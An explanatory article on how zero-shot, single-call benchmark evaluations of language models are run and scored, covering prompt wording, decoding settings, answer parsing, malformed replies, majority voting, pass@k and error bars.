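# Zero-shot, single-call evaluation of language models and the treatment of malformed outputs

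## How a benchmark score is produced from model calls

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, together with a rule for marking the replies. Researchers send the questions to a model, mark the replies and publish the share of correct answers. People use this score to rank models or to decide which one to buy. But the score also depends on how the researchers phrase the request, how many times they ask, and what they do with a reply in which the marking program finds no answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the complete set of such procedures an "evaluation protocol" in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

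Many studies use the cheapest protocol, which is zero-shot and single-call. Zero-shot means that the prompt contains no solved examples. A call is one request to a model and the one reply it returns. In a single-call protocol, each question is sent once and scored on that reply, with no second attempt or vote over several answers.

### From question to reply

Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, gave Google's Gemini-3.8-flash 201 multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. In some of them a car drives past a roadside microphone and the model has to work out its speed. The pitch of the engine drops as the car goes by, and the size of the drop gives the speed:

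v = c × (f₁ − f₂) / (f₁ + f₂)

Here c is the speed of sound, 343 metres per second, and f₁ and f₂ are the pitches before and after the car passes. Take some invented figures: 210 hertz before, 190 after. The speed is then 343 × 20 / 400, or about 17 metres per second, which is 62 kilometres per hour. The four options are speed ranges, and if option B runs from 48 to 66, the answer key holds B. (For the real recordings the key rests on the car's cruise control, so it does not depend on anyone's analysis of the sound.)

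The evaluator first turns this question into a prompt, the input that the model receives. Wei and colleagues ran every question in four versions, which gave the model different amounts of help. In the version with the most help, the prompt contains the recording, the physical rule, a sentence stating the two pitches, the question, and the options A to D. It also instructs the model to work through the problem and finish with a line of the form "Answer: X". There are no solved examples and no system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message).

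Another team could word the prompt differently and still report a score on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes one multiple-choice benchmark whose implementations all use the same questions and answers but differ in the template around them and in the settings. The testing library of EleutherAI, a research group, adds "Let's think step by step" to one such template, while other libraries use other wordings.

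Most evaluators reach commercial models through a hosted API, where the model runs on a provider's computers and the evaluator's program sends a request over the internet and gets text back. The request contains the prompt and, optionally, decoding settings, which control how the model generates its reply. The provider's default applies to any setting the evaluator omits. Requests may also go through an intermediary. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a survey of 241 models, sent every request through OpenRouter, a service that passed each one to a company hosting the model. The researchers did not choose the host, and all the valid answers came from a single host for only 181 of the 241 models.

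The model then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, samples one token according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It stops when it produces a token that marks the end of the reply or reaches the output limit.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The computer divides every score by the temperature T before converting it, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T). A worked example in Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, teaching material from a database company, has three candidate words, with percentages that correspond to scores one point apart, such as 3, 2 and 1. The top word has a probability of 86.7% at temperature 0.5, 66.5% at temperature 1 and 50.6% at temperature 2. Temperature changes the gaps between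 the words' probabilities but not their order. If the candidates to follow "Answer:" were the letters B, C and A with those same scores, the model would return B in about two calls out of three at temperature 1 and in about half of them at temperature 2. At temperature zero it takes the most likely token every time. In a real reply, the draws matter well before the last line, because one different token in the working can change the rest of the calculation.

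Recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they generate before answering. More effort generally improves results but costs more because it uses more tokens.

Evaluators use different settings for their model calls. Wei and colleagues set the temperature to 0, while Epoch AI uses each model's API default. Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes model rankings, states in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. It allows non-reasoning models 16,384 output tokens and reasoning models as many as their developers permit.

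### From reply to score

The model returns text, often several paragraphs, but the answer key holds a single letter, so a program called a parser has to find the letter in the text. Wei and colleagues' parser takes the letter on the final "Answer:" line or, if that line is absent, the last option letter that stands alone. On one task in *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark on cultural norms, the parser instead takes the first standalone letter from A to F.

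The parser's rule for extracting an answer can decide whether a reply counts as correct. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model leaves out the answer line and writes, "A car at 62 km/h falls in range B, well short of C." A parser that takes the last standalone letter returns C, and one that takes the first returns A, because the sentence begins with the article "A", so both mark the reply wrong. Careful evaluators ask for a fixed format to make such errors rare, but the final percentage doesn't show whether any occurred.

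Sometimes the parser finds nothing at all. (The possible causes run from a missing bracket to a refusal.) The evaluator must then decide what a reply without a readable answer is worth, and published studies differ:

- Wei and colleagues' rule is to mark it wrong. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a comparison of successive OpenAI models, follows the same policy, on the ground that a customer's software can do no more with an unreadable reply than with a wrong one.
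- *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), an analysis of a very hard examination for AI models, codes 8.2% of replies as missing data, most of them empty outputs or failed requests. After the researchers had dropped some models and questions, 90 gaps remained in their table, and they coded those as wrong.
- The researchers behind *ScopeBench* ran a more lenient parser over the replies they had stored, and for three models they also sent the prompt a second time.

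A request can also fail in transit or at the server, leaving no reply. Nearly all evaluators then repeat the request, which is a transport retry. Artificial Analysis allows up to 30 attempts before a person looks at the question. Unlike a content retry, which repeats the request because the reply was unreadable, a transport retry doesn't give the model a second chance, since it never gave a first answer.

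In the last step, the evaluator compares each extracted letter with the key, counts the matches and divides by the number of questions. Given only the recording and the question, Gemini-3.8-flash got 59 of the 201 right, or 29.3%. With the rule and the pitches written out, it got 98.5%. No reply in this experiment was unreadable or cut short, so the divisor was 201 throughout. When some replies are unreadable, the evaluator also has to choose the divisor.

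One pass over the whole set of questions is a run. An evaluator can stop after one run or do several and average them.

### The single-call protocol

A zero-shot, single-call protocol is one way to make the choices above. The name specifies only the first two rows of the table, and the other rows show the choices that usually accompany them.

| Choice | Zero-shot, single-call protocol | Alternatives |
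|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | None | A few, placed before the real question |
| Calls per question | One | Several, scored by majority vote (self-consistency) or by the chance that at least one of k answers is right (pass@k) |
| Runs | Usually one | Several, averaged |
| Request fails and no reply exists | Send it again | Record a failure |
| Reply has no readable answer | Do not ask again; mark it wrong or leave it out | Ask again, or repair the reply |
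| Decoding settings | Often none sent, so provider defaults apply | Fixed values for every model |

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, models that can use tools such as a file reader or an e-mail program, act only on requests from people entitled to make them. The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the model must carry it out in one and refuse it in the other. It passes only if it gets both right. The scoring program checks for a particular tool call, as a multiple-choice parser would check for a letter.

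The researchers tested ten models on 270 scenarios under four prompt conditions, running each of the 10,800 combinations once. They did not specify a temperature. They repeated a request only after a rate-limit message or a temporary server error, waiting longer after each failure. When a model produced a tool call with malformed contents, the program put a placeholder in the record and continued. This affected at most one of the 10,800 records.

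This protocol is single-run rather than single-call. An agent has to read a document before it can act on it, so a scenario may take up to five turns, each with its own call. As in single-call evaluation, the model gets one attempt per scenario, and the outcome is final. The turn limit also affects the results. With full information about who may do what, the models completed 62.9% of the legitimate requests, or 66.7% when attempts that hit the limit are excluded.

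One of the four conditions shows the effect of sampling directly. The model receives no information about who is entitled to what, and the two halves of each pair are byte-for-byte identical. A model that always responded to the same input in the same way would act in both halves or in neither, but in about one pair in ten, the models acted in only one half.

### Why researchers choose it

Cost is the obvious reason not to repeat an evaluation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* made 3,330 calls for about 35 US dollars, roughly a cent each, which made five runs affordable. Each reply had to contain only an estimate with a lower and an upper bound, a choice among four causes and an explanation. Long reasoning and agent tasks cost much more per attempt, and five runs of Siu and colleagues' full experiment would have required 54,000 attempts. *Towards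 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organizations that are short of time, expertise or resources, which are also the least able to pay for repetition.

The protocol is also simple to describe and defend, because evaluators don't have to choose solved examples or justify using eight votes instead of sixteen.

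Another argument for zero-shot, single-call evaluation is that it resembles ordinary use. In the notes to *simple-evals*, its small testing library, OpenAI says that plain instructions without examples better reflect how a model performs in realistic usage. This seems right for the missing examples, since few people show a chatbot solved examples before asking a question. It is less convincing for the ban on second attempts, because a person who gets a useless reply asks again.

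Another argument for zero-shot, single-call evaluation is that it treats models equally, since each gets the same prompt, one attempt and no special help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts this argument without reservation only for marking, where the criteria should always be the same. For generating replies, its advice depends on the purpose of the test, because a model's results with a prompt that suits it badly are little guide to what it could do with a better one. Leaving the settings unspecified doesn't guarantee equal conditions either, since providers' defaults may differ. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the output limits also differed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 allowed 1,024 tokens per reply and Gemini 3.1 Pro allowed 4,096.

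None of this makes the protocol a bad one, but a reader of such a score needs to know what a single call measures if the model might have answered differently a minute later, and how the accuracy changes when the evaluator drops unreadable replies from the count. The reader also needs to know whether anyone else can get the same result by sending the same questions to the same hosted model.

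## Testing without worked examples in the prompt

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples of the task, while a few-shot prompt includes some before the real question. Suppose an evaluator wants the French for "bread". The zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French: bread". The few-shot prompt also includes translated pairs, such as "milk" with "lait" and "water" with "eau". Neither prompt changes the model, whereas further training on translated words would.

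Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave these terms their present meaning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

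"Zero-shot" also has an older meaning in image recognition, which still causes confusion. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) defines it as recognising categories that never appear in the training data. For example, a system trained on horses but no zebras might have to identify a zebra from a description that mentions stripes. The newer meaning refers only to the prompt, so a chatbot can answer a multiple-choice question zero-shot even though it has probably been trained on thousands of such questions with their answers. *Task Contamination* (2023) found evidence that some models' training data included examples of the tasks used to test them, and concluded that these models were no longer zero-shot for those tasks.

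Some work falls between the two meanings. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes a model trained to follow instructions on many kinds of task and tested on kinds left out of that training. Several of the test sets still overlapped almost completely with the model's pretraining text. A zero-shot score is therefore not evidence that the task was new to the model.

### Asking for reasoning without showing any

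An evaluator can ask a model to write out the working that leads to its answer, called a chain of thought, without giving it worked examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) named this zero-shot chain-of-thought in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question and compared the results with those of other prompts. The table shows the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and GSM8K.

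| | No solved examples | Eight solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | MultiArith 17.7%, GSM8K 10.4% | MultiArith 33.8%, GSM8K 15.6% |
| Step-by-step working | MultiArith 78.7%, GSM8K 40.7% | MultiArith 93.0%, GSM8K 48.7% |

The working made far more difference than the examples. The original method used two calls. The first produced the working, and the prompt for the second repeated the question and the working and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Evaluators now usually ask for the working and a final answer line in one call.

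Some current models cannot be tested in the way the top row of the table describes. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 produce a chain of thought automatically, as *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) notes. If an evaluator tells such a model to reply with a single letter, the visible reply may well be a single letter, but the model has already generated its working. The letter depends on that working because the model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. Lowering the reasoning effort shortens the working, but some models have no setting that turns it off. Evaluators cannot measure what those models would have answered directly, so they have no equivalent score to compare with an older model's "no reasoning" score.

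### Borderline prompts

A test is zero-shot when its prompt contains no worked examples, even if the model always reasons in its reply. The prompt can still include a format template such as "Finish with a line of the form Answer: X", because the template specifies how to present the answer without showing a solved problem.

The length of a system prompt also does not affect whether a test is zero-shot. A test with ten pages of rules and background is still zero-shot unless a solved question appears anywhere in the prompt, which would make it one-shot. A zero-shot prompt can therefore give a model substantial help. Wei and colleagues used only zero-shot prompts, and supplying the physical rule and the pitches more than tripled Gemini's score.

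A prompt that gives only an example of the answer format is harder to classify. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked models for the number of the correct option and added that, if the first option was correct, the reply should be just 1. They call this zero-shot, which fits the definition above because the prompt contains no solved question. But a format example can provide some of the benefit of a worked one. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by replacing the questions and the working in their examples with "xxx" and keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is ...". These examples still raised the score, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers blanked out the closing phrase too. A study that uses a format example should therefore print its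 prompt, as Lunardi and colleagues do.

### The case for leaving examples out

Others besides OpenAI have defended zero-shot testing as close to ordinary use. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) gave no examples in *SCORE*, a set of robustness tests from NVIDIA, in order to "simulate average user behaviour". Brown and colleagues thought zero-shot was the closest to how people work for at least some tasks, but sometimes "unfairly hard". For example, even a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash wouldn't know which columns to include.

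The second remark points to a real weakness in the argument. A person who reads "I'd go with the second one" understands it, but a parser may need the letter B. The test requires an answer format that ordinary conversation doesn't, yet omits worked examples, which are the easiest way to explain that format. A company that builds a product on a model can also put examples in every prompt, so few-shot prompting may be the ordinary use for that company.

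A better argument for zero-shot testing is that the evaluator doesn't have to choose examples, a choice that can affect the result. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark on extracting data from scanned documents, tested two models with different sets of three examples, and both models' scores changed. The best number of examples also varies by model. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), five models sorted 200 news articles into four categories, and the best number ranged from zero to eight.

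Examples can also mislead reasoning models. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), a model that sees an example worded much like the question often copies the example's steps and sometimes even its conclusion. But *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that on a hard mathematics competition, one example gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for most sizes of DeepSeek's reasoning models, while further examples rarely helped. Evaluators who leave examples out avoid all these decisions but still have to choose the prompt's wording, which can matter as much.

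The argument from equal treatment is the weakest, and measurements support the concern that one prompt doesn't suit every model. Dwivedi and Soni measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. With no examples, Llama 3.3 70B came first of the five models at 0.907 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B came last at 0.525. After a single example, the small model rose to 0.865 and second place, while the large one fell to 0.757 and fourth. With 200 articles and one fixed set of examples, the exact places mean little, but these changes are too large to be chance. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern on a different task. Examples raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku by 25 points and that of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 29, but they did little for most of the strongest models and lowered the accuracy of Claude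 3 Opus by 7 points. Zero-shot and few-shot rankings each describe performance under only one condition.

### Examples also teach the answer format

The main objection to zero-shot testing is that models may give more malformed replies without examples of the expected format. The score then partly measures whether a model happens to use that format. *ZeroTuning* (2025) describes models that sometimes answered "neutral" when they had to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". Adding examples to the prompt made such replies less common.

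*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) measured the effect of adding examples to prompts for models that process speech. Every prompt already contained explicit format instructions. On one group of tasks, a single example raised the share of replies in the correct format from 66.8% to 98.0% for BLSP-Emo and from 60.1% to 98.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 98.7% without examples, while Qwen2-Audio stayed at about 57% even with several. The objection is therefore strongest for models that can follow the format but don't reliably do so from a description.

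Part of the improvement from worked examples can also come from a scoring error. Cheng and colleagues found one in widely used evaluation software for GSM8K. Its parser took the last number in a reply as the answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a box. If a model boxed the correct answer, 18, and then wrote "dollars for 3 tickets", the parser extracted 3. Models given examples tended to end with the answer, so they lost fewer marks. After the researchers corrected the parser for every condition, most recent models did no better with eight examples than with none. Some weaker or older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still improved with examples, which suggests that they also learned something about the arithmetic.

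In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), adding one example to the prompt raised a small model's F1 from 3.7% to 30.8% on extracting concepts from incident reports. The example showed both what to extract and how to write it down, and the experiment did not measure these two effects separately.

Leaving out examples matters less for a more capable model. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on six tasks, with prompts that strictly limited the form of the answer. The model averaged 74.5% with no examples and between 76.9% and 77.8% with 100 to 300 examples. Zero-shot prompting did best on yes-or-no reading questions, at 90.0%. The researchers found no significant difference between the best and second-best prompting methods on any task they tested, but this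 doesn't settle whether examples are better than none, because zero-shot was usually not one of those two methods.

Examples can also teach the wrong format. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, three examples helped most models with question answering and summaries but made them notably worse at mathematics and science. The examples gave answers without the reasoning behind them, and the researchers suspect that the models imitated them and stopped reasoning.

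Dwivedi and Soni found that unreadable replies became more common as they added examples. With their first parser, the share for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 19.5% with no examples to 76% with five. A second parser brought both figures down to 2% or less, so the count of malformed outputs depended more on the parser than on the examples. They attribute the first parser's high figures to long replies that mention the category only at the end. This explanation is doubtful, because the first parser, as printed, would find a category name anywhere in a reply, and their sample reply is longer than the 20 tokens they allowed.

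Clearer instructions are an alternative to examples, but they don't always work. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and Park (2026) asked for answers to mathematics problems in JSON, a strict data format. With a short format instruction, GPT-4o produced no usable answers because it wrapped the JSON in extra formatting marks. When the researchers used their own method to improve the prompt, 95.2% of GPT-4o's answers were both correct and usable.

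### How far a new wording moves the score

Kojima and colleagues had already found that small changes in a prompt's wording could greatly affect scores. On MultiArith, the model scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" The phrase that asked for the final answer also affected scores. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with another. Since guessing would give about 50%, the lower figure probably reflects replies that the parser couldn't read as yes or no.

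*SCORE* tests the effect of prompt wording systematically. Nalbandyan and colleagues wrote ten ordinary prompts, none designed to trip a model up, and ran nine open models with each. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, the abstract reports that accuracy changed by up to 10 points. The results section gives a wider range, from 1.3 points for the steadiest model to 15.2 for the least steady, even without one prompt that did badly with every model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the changes ranged from 2 to 7.9 points.

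The excluded prompt began with an instruction to reply with only a single letter. Mistral Large scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro with this prompt and at least 59% with every other prompt. Nalbandyan and colleagues call this "a curious phenomenon" and offer no explanation. The score was probably lower because this prompt, unlike the other nine, did not allow the model to write out its working.

The researchers also measured consistency, the share of all pairs of answers to the same question that agree. Ten prompts give 45 pairs. If the model answers B to eight prompts and C to two, 28 pairs agree on B and one agrees on C, so consistency is 29 out of 45, or 64%. On MMLU-Pro, consistency ranged from 46.7% for Mistral Nemo to 79.8% for Llama 3.1 405B. The order of the options also affected accuracy, which varied by 4 to 13.5 points when the researchers moved the correct answer to the same position in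 every question and tried each position in turn.

Lunardi and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and reworded the questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered the original and the paraphrases. The options and their order stayed the same, and the researchers always took a model's most likely answer, so random sampling did not cause any of the variation. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. This average probably understates the problem for useful models. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as if they always chose the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent.

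The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 versions of each benchmark, with a randomly drawn wording for each question. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse on these versions than on the original, five did about the same and one did better. This count is a poor measure of the size of the drop, because an average over thousands of questions hardly varies from one draw to the next, so even a small loss puts a model among the 28. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged about 0.59 on the original wording and 0.54 on the first paraphrase, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions. The order of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark.

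Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the original questions in training. Older benchmarks, which had more time to leak into training data, showed the effect somewhat more often, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was not significant. Some machine-written paraphrases may also be worse questions than the originals, and the researchers plan to check them by hand.

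Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) dispute that wording matters so much. In *Flaw or Artifact?* they tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and marked the answers in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When a second language model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

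This is strong evidence against studies that use the older method, but *SCORE* marks written replies, so the criticism only partly applies to it. Its parser looks only for the phrase "The best answer is", so some of the variation may come from correct answers that it missed. Rewording a prompt can cause such misses. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) cites work by Liu and Meng in which a paraphrase was enough to make a model stop following the requested format, even at temperature zero.

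Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers, and the results are less reassuring than the half-point figure. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. On the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the template. A model's average score can stay almost the same across prompts while the set of questions it answers correctly changes.

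## One answer per question, majority votes and repeated runs

The set of questions a model gets right can also change when the prompt stays the same. A hosted model usually samples its tokens, so each question has some probability, p, that a single call returns the correct answer. This may be 0.99 for a question that is easy for the model and 0.02 for one far beyond its ability, and many questions fall somewhere between. Evaluators can't observe p directly, because each call shows only whether one answer was right. If they make several calls, they can combine the results in ways that measure quite different things.

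Suppose a benchmark has three questions, each with two possible answers, and p is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. An evaluator could score one call per question, score the majority answer of three calls, or give credit if at least one of three calls is right (pass@3).

| Chance of a correct answer (p) | One call | Majority of three | At least one of three (pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
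| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.657 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.864 |

The single-call score estimates the average of p. To win a majority of three, the model must be right at least twice, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For the middle question that is 0.216 + 0.432, or 0.648. Pass@3 fails only if all three calls are wrong, so its value is 1 − (1 − p)³.

All three averages describe the same model correctly, and none is a more precise version of another. Voting lowers the score on the hardest question from 0.300 to 0.216 because the wrong answer is more common there, so extra votes make it more likely to get the majority. With unlimited votes, the first two questions would score 1 and the last would score 0, for an average of 0.667. Pass@k with unlimited attempts would reach 1. More calls therefore move both scores further from 0.600.

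### Self-consistency: scoring the most frequent answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave each model a few worked examples, sampled 40 replies to every question, extracted the final answer from each reply and kept the most common answer, regardless of the working behind it. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one correct answer, while wrong answers are less likely to match each other.

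On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Google's PaLM model scored 56.5% with a single reply and 74.4% with a majority vote. The model produced the single reply by always choosing the most likely token, so the 17.9-point gap is the difference between two ways of using the model and doesn't show that 56.5% was a poor measurement of single-reply performance. Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole reply, which gave only 59.9%. Adjusting that probability for the reply's length raised the score to 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes.

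With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority, as long as no wrong answer is more common. The result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored replies to one question, eight of them correct. An evaluator draws nine of the 20 at random and takes the most frequent answer. The vote is correct 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong replies all contain the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all contain different answers. In both cases, single-call accuracy is 40% and the chance that at least one of the nine is right (pass@9) is 99.9%. An evaluator who stored only right-or-wrong marks can therefore calculate pass@k later, but not the accuracy of a vote.

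In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy, using 64 replies from each of two small models to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. However, it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because the gains on some other questions were large, up to 66 percentage points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

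This is an example of the third row of the table on a real benchmark. The percentages sound worse than they are because they count any loss, however small, even on questions the model almost always got wrong anyway. The models were also weak for this test, with Llama scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing. For a stronger model, the correct answer would be the most frequent one on more of the questions, so fewer would get worse.

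On easier material, voting changes less. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models more than 2,000 questions zero-shot, three times each. They reported scores for the first run and for a majority vote over all three. The vote added 1 to 5 points to the models' overall scores and lowered none. Most of the models already scored above 90%, so there was little to gain. Another model marked the free-text replies, so the researchers presumably took the vote over the marks, not the answers. A user could not do the same, because marking requires the answer key.

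Voting also hides malformed outputs, since replies without a readable answer are not counted. Gui and colleagues point out that if one reply of three is correct and the other two are unreadable, the correct answer wins. A user who made one call would have had only a one-in-three chance of getting a readable answer.

### Pass@k: at least one correct answer in k attempts

A model that only occasionally writes a correct program can still be useful to a programmer, who can run each program and discard those that fail. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

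The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and check whether any of them works, but the result varies a lot from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that worked, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs that contain no working one. With ten programs, three of which work, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 35 of those contain only failures. Pass@3 is then 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%. Simply putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 65.7%, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

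Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one problem shown in the paper, each program had a 0.5% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one of 100 programs passes is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%, so a problem that the model almost never solves with a single program can still add substantially to the pass@100 score.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system in which an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k programs. Without the oracle, most of the benefit disappears. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one program per problem. It solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 programs, but only 44.5% when they picked the program whose tokens the model rated most probable on average.

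For multiple-choice questions pass@k is a poor measure, because nobody can test a letter the way a programmer tests a program. A system that guesses blindly among four options has a pass@10 of 94%. Pass@1, on the other hand, is the same quantity as single-call accuracy, even if an evaluator estimates it from 200 replies. (Asking again only after an unreadable reply also changes what the score measures, but under a different rule.)

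The best temperature also depends on k. For a smaller Codex model, 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. Using one temperature for both figures therefore lowers at least one of them.

### Averaging runs keeps the target

Suppose an evaluator runs a whole benchmark five times and gets 58%, 63%, 61%, 57% and 61%. Each score estimates the mean of p, and their average, 60%, estimates it with less noise. A majority vote over the same five replies to each question would estimate a different quantity. Both procedures use the same data, so a reader who knows only that "each question was run five times" can't tell which number the study reports.

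A simulation on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed shows what happens when an evaluator confuses the accuracy of a majority vote with that of a single call. A model with a true single-call accuracy of 70% classified 200 items, and the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. They did this 2,000 times. When they averaged five runs and calculated the interval correctly, it contained 70% in 95.2% of the trials. When they first took the most frequent of three answers to each item, the interval contained 70% in only 6.7% of the trials, and with five answers it never did. These intervals estimated the accuracy of the vote. With two possible labels and a 70% chance of being right on every item, a vote of three is right 78% of the time.

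Someone who plans to deploy a system that uses majority voting should test it with majority voting. But it is a mistake to treat the voted score as a less noisy measurement of how a single call would perform.

### The error of a single run

A score from one run can differ from the model's true average for two reasons. The benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have chosen, and the model might answer the same questions differently in another run. The three-question example shows how to separate these two sources of error.

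Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the average is 0.6, so the variance of a single score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between questions account for 0.06 of this. The chances of scoring 1 are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 away from their average, and the mean of the squares is 0.06. The remaining 0.18 is variation within questions. Each question has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is its chance of scoring 1, and the mean of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.21 is 0.18.

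Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true average. With n questions, K runs, a variance B between questions and an average variance W within them, it is

standard error = √((B + W/K) / n)

For 200 questions like those in the example, one run has a standard error of √(0.24/200), or 3.5 points, so a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67% (1.96 standard errors either side). Unlimited runs would remove W and leave a standard error of √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points. Repeats can't reduce the error below that, because they don't add questions.

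An evaluator with only one run can still calculate the 3.5 points. When answers are marked right or wrong, the formula reduces to √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score, and this includes both kinds of variation. But the evaluator can't tell from a single run how the total divides into B and W.

The formula relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but gives inadequate estimates of uncertainty for small ones. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has a calculated standard error of zero, even though it could still get other questions wrong.

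### Repeats of a question are not new questions

Five runs of 200 questions produce 1,000 answers, but n = 1,000 is wrong for the simple formula because the five answers to each question share that question's difficulty. If a model can't do a question at all, four more answers to it add no information. Miller therefore recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those 200 averages.

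The correct error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator interested in the model's ability on this kind of question needs an error that accounts for the choice of questions. If they only want the model's average on these exact 200 questions, they can leave B out, and the error becomes √(W / (nK)). The table gives both errors for the example, in points, along with the error obtained by wrongly treating every answer as a separate question.

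| Runs | Error for questions of this kind | Error for these 200 questions only | All answers treated as separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
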